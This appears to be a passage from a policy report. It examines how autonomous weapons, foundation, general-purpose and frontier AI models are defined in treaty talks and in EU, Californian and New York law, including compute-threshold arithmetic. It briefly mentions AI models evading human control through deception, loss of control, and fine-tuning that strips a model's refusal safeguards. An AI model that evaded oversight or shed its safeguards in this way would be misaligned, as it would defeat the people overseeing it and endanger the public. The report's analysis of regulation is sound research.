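A person can exercise judgement before launching a weapon, while control suggests some influence over what the weapon does afterwards. An officer who studies an area, concludes that the only radars there belong to the enemy and launches a Harpy has exercised judgement. Whether the officer controls the Harpy while it circles and searches is debatable.

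The December 2025 Geneva draft combined the two terms and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase included each side's preferred word, and "context-appropriate" let states decide how much judgement and control was enough. The draft then listed more definite measures, including limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The system was also not to make significant changes to its own mission without human intervention. But the draft used "should" for these measures, which is weaker than the "must" it used for holding individuals accountable.

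The draft omits the word "meaningful" but keeps much of what Stop Killer Robots meant by "meaningful human control". The campaign's *Statement on Box V*, delivered in Geneva in March 2026, still used the term, welcoming parts of the draft as components of meaningful human control and urging states to keep them.

### Software that recommends targets

Maven is what specialists call a decision-support system, which produces assessments and recommendations but applies no force itself. Sari's other examples include Habsora, which the Israeli military reportedly uses to cross-check intelligence and suggest targets in Gaza. At least one person must always act on the software's output before an attack takes place, though Sari notes that this person may do little more than confirm what the software proposes.

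US forces used Maven, which the company Palantir supplies, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

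Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

If a human did make the final decision, Maven was not an autonomous weapon under any of the five definitions. That does not establish how much thought went into the decision. A thousand targets in a day averages one every minute and a half, but many people can review targets at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each.

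The law of war still requires those who plan these attacks to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, whatever software they use. A treaty on autonomous weapons could add more specific duties. Under the December 2025 draft, for instance, states were to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for LAWS. If the press reports about Minab are right, over-reliance on software contributed to the deaths of children in an attack that clause would not have covered. The definition leaves out far too much if its purpose is to keep people thinking before they kill, but less if its purpose is to stop machines from attacking by themselves.

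An earlier draft, from August 2024, covered systems that could perform all three functions themselves "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, that phrase could have covered some targeting software, at least where it formed part of a weapon system. The phrase was gone by November, which clearly narrowed the rule's possible scope. But militaries that rely on such software had an obvious interest in the deletion, so the change in wording may only have reflected what they wanted.

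Supporters of a treaty also had reasons to leave out decision-support systems. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) confirm that the Geneva characterization would not cover these systems. They warn that adding them could reopen the whole question of definition and take the talks "back to square one".

The final wording may have brought some of the software back into the definition. EJIL:Talk! points out that earlier drafts required the technological components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which suggested that the weapon could not work without them. The final phrase, "operating together", is looser, so a distant sensor or a program that analyses its data might count if it can feed targets to an autonomous weapon. The chair of the talks said the new phrase meant the same as the old one. If EJIL:Talk!'s reading is right, the definition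 might cover a program like Maven when it sends its output to an armed drone, but would not cover it when the output goes to an analyst.

### What the Geneva text would forbid

A broad definition achieves little if the rules attached to it are weak. The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of LAWS that cannot comply with the law of war or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Both prohibitions largely restate obligations that states already have.

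ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July 2026 version as a basis for negotiations and called its definition "workable and principled". But the ICRC said two omissions significantly undermined the text, including the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted this ban because such weapons would risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers in almost any realistic battle it could imagine. Police forces might also acquire them.

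The other omission was a limit on what autonomous weapons may attack. Earlier drafts had restricted them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to its normal route. The bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying the soldiers, and a weapon that relies on an earlier description might strike it after they have left.

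States may have agreed on the definition partly because the rules attached to it are weak. A military power gives up very little by agreeing that Phalanx and the Harpy are autonomous weapons if the rules mostly repeat the law it already accepts.

### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group had worked since 2023 under a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted those elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the final report for understating the progress made, but judged it sufficient to begin negotiations. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's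 *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November. Peru's ambassador had proposed concluding negotiations by 2028 on a "draft protocol", a binding addition to the convention. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted them concluded a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries had backed a resolution at the UN. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) treats the vote as evidence of broad support for controls.

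Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the group's count from halfway through the conference. The legal news service Jurist describes the same states as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a weaker claim. The convention has 128 parties, and any of them can block a decision.

Russia and the United States were the main opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, plainly favours a treaty but gives a specific account of how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative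 to "protocol". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. In a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting and called it "a significant step forward". Løvold reported on the same day that the conference had failed to launch negotiations. "Elaborate", a negotiating term, is consistent with both accounts.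 The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

### Definitions, consensus and military interests

Disagreement about definitions did not directly block the treaty in November. The expert group had adopted its characterization of autonomous weapons by consensus ten weeks earlier, with Russia and the United States taking part. The wording disputes that Løvold reports from the final days were about what states would do and whether they would be bound to do it.

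Debate over definitions took up much of the preceding decade. At the 2017 session, some participants said it was premature or unhelpful even to start work on them. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a UN research institute's warning that supporters and opponents of the weapons would each look for a definition "that serves their aims and interests". A state that opposes any treaty can delay one for years by arguing about the meaning of "select". Such arguments can also be sincere, because it is hard to say who selects a target. The drafts alone do not show which states were stalling.

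Military interests and the consensus rule explain the result better than the 2026 wording does. Britain and the United States said in 2017 that a ban was premature, and Russia was blocking negotiations before there was an agreed text. These positions were on record before the 2026 wording existed, so nobody has to infer them from the outcome. The consensus rule then let a few states' objections decide the matter for all 128. Under majority voting, 98 states would probably have obtained a mandate to negotiate.

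Supporters of a treaty might not have obtained the one they wanted. SIPRI's researchers note that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect, and that some states value the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because those powers still attend. A treaty made elsewhere would depend on stigma to influence the states that stayed out, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did.

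The definition could become a bigger obstacle in the next two years. According to EJIL:Talk!, the questions that the September text left open will probably return in any negotiation. States accepted the terms "operating together" and "capable" in a non-binding report, but they would have much more reason to dispute them in a binding protocol.

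## "Foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI"

The large AI models behind chatbots have no single purpose. The same model can draft a letter, write malicious software or rank job applicants, so anyone who writes rules for these models must choose a feature to define them by. "Foundation model" refers to how developers build a model and others adapt it, "general-purpose AI" to how many tasks it can do, and "frontier AI" to how close it comes to the most capable models, or to how much harm it could do.

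People often use "foundation model" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, as Maas observes in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*. This did little harm in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual example of both. The distinction matters more once lawmakers have to specify which developers owe which duties.

### What each term picks out

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. The report applied the term to any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included GPT-3 and BERT, a language model that Google had already built into its search engine.

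Bommasani and colleagues thought "language model" was too narrow, because the same methods also worked on images and proteins. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that these models are unfinished until someone adapts them. "Foundation" did convey that, along with the danger that many products built on one model would all inherit its defects, including its biases. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether the foundation was trustworthy, but some listeners still heard the word as praise. Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Stanford workshop that the models were "castles in the air".

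The EU settled on roughly the term that the Stanford group had rejected. Its 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many products. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example, so a model built another way could also qualify.

"Frontier AI" began as a plain description of advanced research. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traces the phrase to about 2018, when several early uses came from Chinese news sources and had no special link with danger.

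In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Seven of the 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations. The paper avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse its subject with the EU's.

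Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because even the most advanced one cannot exceed its own capabilities. The British government later solved this problem by using "match or exceed", and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* follows that wording.

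Some of Anderljung's co-authors also preferred to ask whether a developer was going beyond existing capabilities. A regulator could apply that test without first determining whether the model was dangerous. But the test can give the opposite answer to a definition based on danger.

| Case | Foundation model | General-purpose AI model (EU) | Frontier AI, by danger | Frontier AI, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
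| GPT-4 in July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| GPT-4 in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| BERT | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| A drug-discovery model that can design poisons | No | No | No | No |
| A cheap chatbot, well behind the leaders, that can help a novice make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These answers apply the definitions as written, and a regulator might disagree with some of them. GPT-4's status in 2023 is unclear because Anderljung and colleagues thought no model then in use appeared to have the capabilities they feared, yet their definition also covers models that *could* have them. BERT probably falls outside the EU's term because it is small and needs separate adaptation for most tasks.

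Researchers asked a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models like this one out of their definition of "frontier AI" because they thought more targeted laws would suit such models better. If those laws have gaps, the definition leaves out too much for anyone trying to prevent chemical weapons.

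### From "system" to "model" in the EU

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act attached duties mainly to particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. It did not cover general-purpose AI models, according to the introductory note to the final Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council*. It was unclear how the proposal applied to a company that sold a model without naming a use for it.

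The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first proposed that selling a general purpose AI system would not by itself bring a company under the AI Act. Under an early draft of Article 52a, a customer who put the system to a regulated use would become its legal "provider" and take on the duties. This suited large developers, but a small firm building a hiring tool would have been responsible for a model it had not trained and could not easily inspect.

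France, then chairing the Council, reversed the approach in May 2022. Its text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), put duties on developers whose systems might be put to high-risk uses. They would have to manage risks, check their data, document their work, and make their systems accurate and secure. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. Larger ones could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

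The French definition was too broad. It covered any AI system intended for "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", so it would have included a program that only turned speech into text, because doctors, courts and call centres could all use one. The definition depended on how many settings a system suited, whereas the final Act's definition depends on how many distinct tasks a model can do.

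The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) then postponed the duties by leaving it to later secondary legislation to specify how the high-risk requirements would apply to general purpose AI. BusinessEurope, an employers' lobby, still complained that regulating general purpose AI so broadly went against the Act's risk-based approach. Member states' representatives had unanimously approved the text on 18 November (Council of the EU, 2022), twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council adopted it in December.

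In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a new Article 28b on "foundation models", with a definition that closely followed Stanford's. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to register their models in an EU database and, if the models generated text or images, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply to developers of every size and to open-source models.

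The change from "system" to "model" mattered more than the change from "general purpose" to "foundation". GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. Parliament's rules would have bound OpenAI when it released GPT-4, before any customer had found a use for it.

### The objections of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy came out against Parliament's rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish short descriptions of each model's abilities and limits and would face no sanctions at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI, had lobbied against the rules.

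Spain, which by then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) called its subject "general-purpose AI models", combining the Council's "general-purpose" with Parliament's "model". Spain's stated reason was that this made the approach "technology-neutral". The term also helped in negotiations because each institution kept part of its vocabulary.

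The compromise also split developers into two tiers. All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, give information to companies that built on those models, and take steps to respect copyright. Developers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattacks.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December, reduced the duties in the lower tier. It moved evaluation to the upper tier and added adversarial testing there (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Open-source developers in the lower tier were exempt from most duties, but they still needed a copyright policy and had to summarise their training data. The term "foundation models" remained in one sentence about copyright, apparently by oversight.

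The final Act kept the two tiers and set a threshold for training computation to help identify the upper one. An EU Code of Practice later set out ways to comply. Mistral and Google both have general duties under the Act, and the developers of the most capable models have stricter ones.

Replacing "foundation" with "general-purpose" probably changed little. Both terms covered the best-known products of 2023, and the duties shrank because three large governments wanted them to. The move from systems to models did change who owed the duties. ChatGPT's success would have given Parliament a reason to regulate OpenAI directly whatever its products were called, but Stanford's term may have made the rules easier to draft because it described something a developer could be responsible for before anyone had chosen a use.

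### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley Park

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it was calling the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. *Frontier AI* points out that the government's new definition matched one that Anderljung and two co-authors had published in a blog post in July. That definition came from a paper partly written by company employees, and the government adopted it about two months after the blog post appeared.

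Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* notes that officials behind such initiatives presented frontier AI as a turning point in history. Four discussions on the first day covered its risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society such as bias and election interference. In its introduction to the summit, the government said that other international and domestic processes were best placed to address wider problems of bias, misinformation and job losses.

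The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. It used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time, and for some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The poison-designing model that Anderljung and colleagues had left out might therefore qualify. The declaration warned of possible "catastrophic" harm and mentioned fairness, privacy and bias more briefly. Because it imposed no legal duties, the United States and China could both sign without settling exactly which models it covered.

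The declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A month later, during the EU's negotiations, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* repeated those words in a passage explaining systemic risk and credited them to "international approaches". EU negotiators also adopted the idea of a frontier, though not the word, by tying the upper tier to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

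They also listed harmful bias and disinformation alongside loss of control. But the draft defined systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Much weaker models can also be biased, so a developer could argue that ordinary bias is not a systemic risk.

Before the summit opened, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, wrote that the government had let the industry set the agenda, that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The phrase was in use by 2018, so OpenAI probably did not coin it, but its staff helped write the 2023 paper that gave it its current meaning. Stilgoe's dismissal of the risks now looks mistaken, because AI systems can find and exploit software weaknesses by themselves, which was one of the dangers the paper named.

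Other critics objected to what the summit left out. A fringe event the day before covered policing and borders, workers' rights, surveillance and the climate. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said in London that when a faulty algorithm takes away an elderly man's health cover, that is existential for him. Noel Sharkey had spent years answering the charge that killer robots were science fiction. He now made a similar charge, saying that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems", such as biased systems already used in policing and job interviews.

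The critics were right that "frontier AI", under any of these definitions, excludes tools that flag benefit claims and cameras that recognise faces, however many people they harm. They had a weaker case if they blamed the term for the government's agenda, because the government was already interested in extreme risks before the July paper came out. The taskforce's chair had published an essay warning of "God-like AI" in April, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a summit on AI safety in June. The term gave the government a convenient way to limit its agenda and a reason to send other subjects elsewhere.

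*Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, answers the more general charge that attention to frontier systems distracts from present harms. It defends looking ahead, as long as writers are humble about what they know and keep to futures that are reasonably easy to understand from present knowledge. This argument supports studying frontier systems, but it does not show that a summit had to study so little else.

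### Objections to the word "frontier"

In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. Critics often complain that the term flatters developers. Belonging to the Frontier Model Forum makes a company sound like a pioneer, and even a warning that its product may be dangerous implies that the product is remarkable. *Frontier AI* compares the word "frontier" to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because the word can suggest innovation or existential danger. A developer can therefore use it both to impress investors and to worry ministers.

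The word "frontier" also has a colonial history. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2024) write that the idea of the American West as land free to take helped settlers justify taking it from the people who lived there. They call this a "permission structure" and see the same thing in AI. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land and still staked private claims to the minerals they found. AI companies, they argue, have likewise trained models on copyrighted work without a tested legal justification. They also cite the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process data, some of it describing murder and child abuse.

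Sanders and Schneier describe this conduct vividly but do not show that the word "frontier" encouraged it. AI companies were already collecting copyrighted text before "frontier AI" became popular, and two of the essay's examples, Uber and Airbnb, broke rules without the phrase. Sanders and Schneier also mention the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that uses the same image in its name and has opposed government surveillance for decades. The British government used the word largely as a warning.

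The complaint that "frontier" narrows attention to a few firms has better evidence behind it. If regulators treat the most capable models as the problem, a handful of companies become both the main targets of regulation and the main source of expertise about it. Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules informed by company experts could favour the industry, and that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. They recommended detailed input from academics and civil society before governments implemented any of their proposals.

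### What a narrow category made possible

Supporters of a narrow category reply that it lets governments regulate the largest developers and leave most others alone. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. Training a model at the threshold they suggested would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. They thought models from small developers would add very little to overall risk.

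The EU negotiations support part of this argument. Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models, which three governments resisted. A deal followed after negotiators reserved the heaviest duties for a small upper tier, and governments that had asked for self-regulation then accepted binding rules. But negotiators were also in a hurry to finish before the European elections of June 2024, so the narrow tier may not fully explain the deal.

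The EU did this without the word "frontier", which suggests that the narrow category helped and the name did not matter. Regulators can also spare small developers without a category of advanced models. The French text of 2022 did so by exempting small and medium-sized companies. But that exemption would probably have covered Mistral in 2023, when it had only a few dozen employees and was already training some of Europe's most capable models. A category based on the model rather than the size of the company can exempt a university laboratory and still include a small company that builds a powerful model.

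Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of "frontier AI" was too imprecise for regulation. The British government could still use it for a summit agenda, which would not be tested in court. When legislators in California and New York later put "frontier" into statutes, they had to define it more precisely, and they did so largely with numerical thresholds.

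## How laws define a frontier model in numbers

California and New York define a "frontier model" mainly by whether its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. A court can find that out, but it would struggle to decide whether a model is "highly capable". The European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, one-tenth as many.

### Why drafters chose training compute

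Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why this measure appeals to regulators. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Regulators can also define and verify compute fairly easily. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted a high threshold because it automatically exempts small developers.

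The EU AI Act's test for a general-purpose AI model is "significant generality", which is hard for a company to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a number based on compute. The Commission chose compute because it thought listing every task such a model should perform was unfeasible, but it conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

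A compute threshold also lets developers know before training starts whether they will have duties, because they plan their computing in advance. Abilities can be tested only once a model exists. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the upper threshold, even if training has not finished.

### Working out the number

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

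C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameter.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of the largest model Meta released in 2024:

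6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but a little over a third of the 10^26 used in American texts. In Europe, the developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but in California the model would not count as a frontier model. To reach 10^26 without making the model bigger, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

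The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed actually used. The Commission lets them choose either method and allows an error of 30 per cent. An error of that size would not change whether the model above crosses the threshold, but it could for a model close to it.

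A threshold also depends on which operations count. For the upper threshold, the Commission includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating private training data, even data the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments.

### The main texts compared

| Text | Defined term | Threshold | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | "dual-use foundation model" | Reporting above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such models or intending to |
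| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "covered model" | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; a lower threshold for fine-tuned versions | The model's developer |
| California SB 53 (2025) | "frontier model" | Above 10^26 operations | "Frontier developer"; more duties for a "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in March 2026) | "frontier model" | Above 10^26 operations | The same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
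| EU AI Act | "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" | Presumed above 10^25 operations | The "provider" that puts the model on the EU market |
| EU guidelines (2025) | "general-purpose AI model" | Above 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The "provider" |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | "covered frontier model" | A classified test of cyber capabilities | Developers that volunteer |

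The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that "dual-use foundation model", "frontier model" and the EU's term are not synonyms. However, President Biden's order, the vetoed California bill and the enacted one each used a different term with the same threshold of 10^26, so the choice of term seems to have had little effect on which general models were large enough to qualify.

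Legislators changed the conditions attached to the number much more than the number itself. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a state body would have set the number of operations from 2027, but the test of $100 million in computing costs would have stayed. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would gradually have exempted models just above a fixed number of operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting partly that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

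A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Another California Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits "to address opposition concerns". The companies' interests explain these changes better than the switch from "covered" to "frontier" does.

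New York then replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The definition of "frontier model" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now almost word for word the same as the one in AGORA's copy of California's law.

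The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than compute to define covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after a classified assessment of those capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

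The administration finished the details in August 2026 but kept them private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework included or what the thresholds were. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The order itself says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

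### A small model distilled from a large one

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent". The student can inherit much of the parent's ability at a fraction of the cost.

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above is the parent, and another company trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for the student. Under the EU guidelines, the company must also count the computing used to generate any training text from the parent that is not public, but not the computing used to train the parent. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion such tokens would add 8 × 10^23. The total of about 1.5 × 10^24 is still far below 10^25. The student would pass the threshold if the parent had generated all 15 trillion tokens, since that alone would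 take 1.2 × 10^25.

The answer may be different if the parent's own developer makes the student. The Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The developer's duties for the parent would then probably extend to the student.

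California's act counts the original training run and any "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model. It does not mention distillation, and a student model trained from scratch looks more like a new model than a modified one. New York's original act covered distilled models. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 essay for the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments replaced that clause with California's language. This narrowed the act more clearly than any change of name in these texts did. The state apparently wanted to match California, so the deletion is not evidence that it thought distilled models were safe.

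### A model that improves with computing at the time of use

Some models give better answers when they can work on a question for longer, or try it many times and pick the best attempt. This extra computing does not add to their training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays below the American threshold no matter how much computing its users buy, even if that computing lets it do things a larger model could not do in a quick answer.

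Caputo (2025) argued that rules based on the scale of initial training would weaken because growing evidence showed developers moving away from that way of improving models. The point about the rules is sound, but developers did not stop doing large training runs. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027. California's threshold also counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward that developers use to teach models to reason, but not the computation used to run the trained model.

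The EU can handle this case because its 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption. The legal test is still how a model compares with the most advanced ones, so a model below the threshold can qualify based on its capabilities. The Commission can also designate such a model itself. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it is not among the most advanced, but cannot avoid classification by arguing that safeguards have removed the risk.

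### A modified open-weight model

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can change how the models behave. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a company that modifies another developer's model takes on that developer's duties.

In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the worked example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A modifier who cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which can make the test stricter. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

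Either number is far too high to cover fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which worries many safety researchers but takes very little computing. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its criterion. It could still rely on the broader test, since removing a powerful model's safeguards clearly changes its systemic risk. But a company that had stayed under the one-third figure would have a good argument that the Commission had told it that it had no new obligations.

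In the version of SB 1047 that the Assembly analysis describes, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations produced a new covered model. SB 53 is harder to apply to fine-tuned models. It counts the computing used in the original training run, so a lightly modified frontier model seems to remain a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold, and a small company that spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning has not. On that reading, the company has none of a frontier developer's duties, even though its modified model is a frontier model.

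### Are the thresholds out of date?

Maldonado argues that there is "no strong technical basis" for the current definitions. When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Epoch AI projects more than 200 such models by 2030, although the threshold was meant to cover only a handful. Meanwhile, better training methods and distillation let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so the definitions also increasingly miss models as capable as those they cover.

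The Center for Data Innovation is a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, and Maldonado describes over-inclusion as "a compliance tax" on developers of harmless models. This objection is weaker than it looks, because two hundred models could come from a few dozen companies, and in California and New York the most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about under-inclusion is stronger, and the distilled and modified models support it. The California legislature partly concedes this in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

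Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. Such a definition would deal with distillation and computing at the time of use, because testers would look at what a model can do regardless of how it gained those abilities. But it would lose the advantages that led drafters to choose compute. Developers could not be sure before training whether they would have duties, and whoever designed the tests would have great influence over who passed them. Executive Order 14409 already uses a capability test, but the test is secret, so outsiders cannot check how the government applies it.

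The number is easier to update in the EU than in California. The European Commission can change its thresholds without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must consider changes every year, but it can only recommend them to the legislature.

### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that laws on frontier AI cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper.

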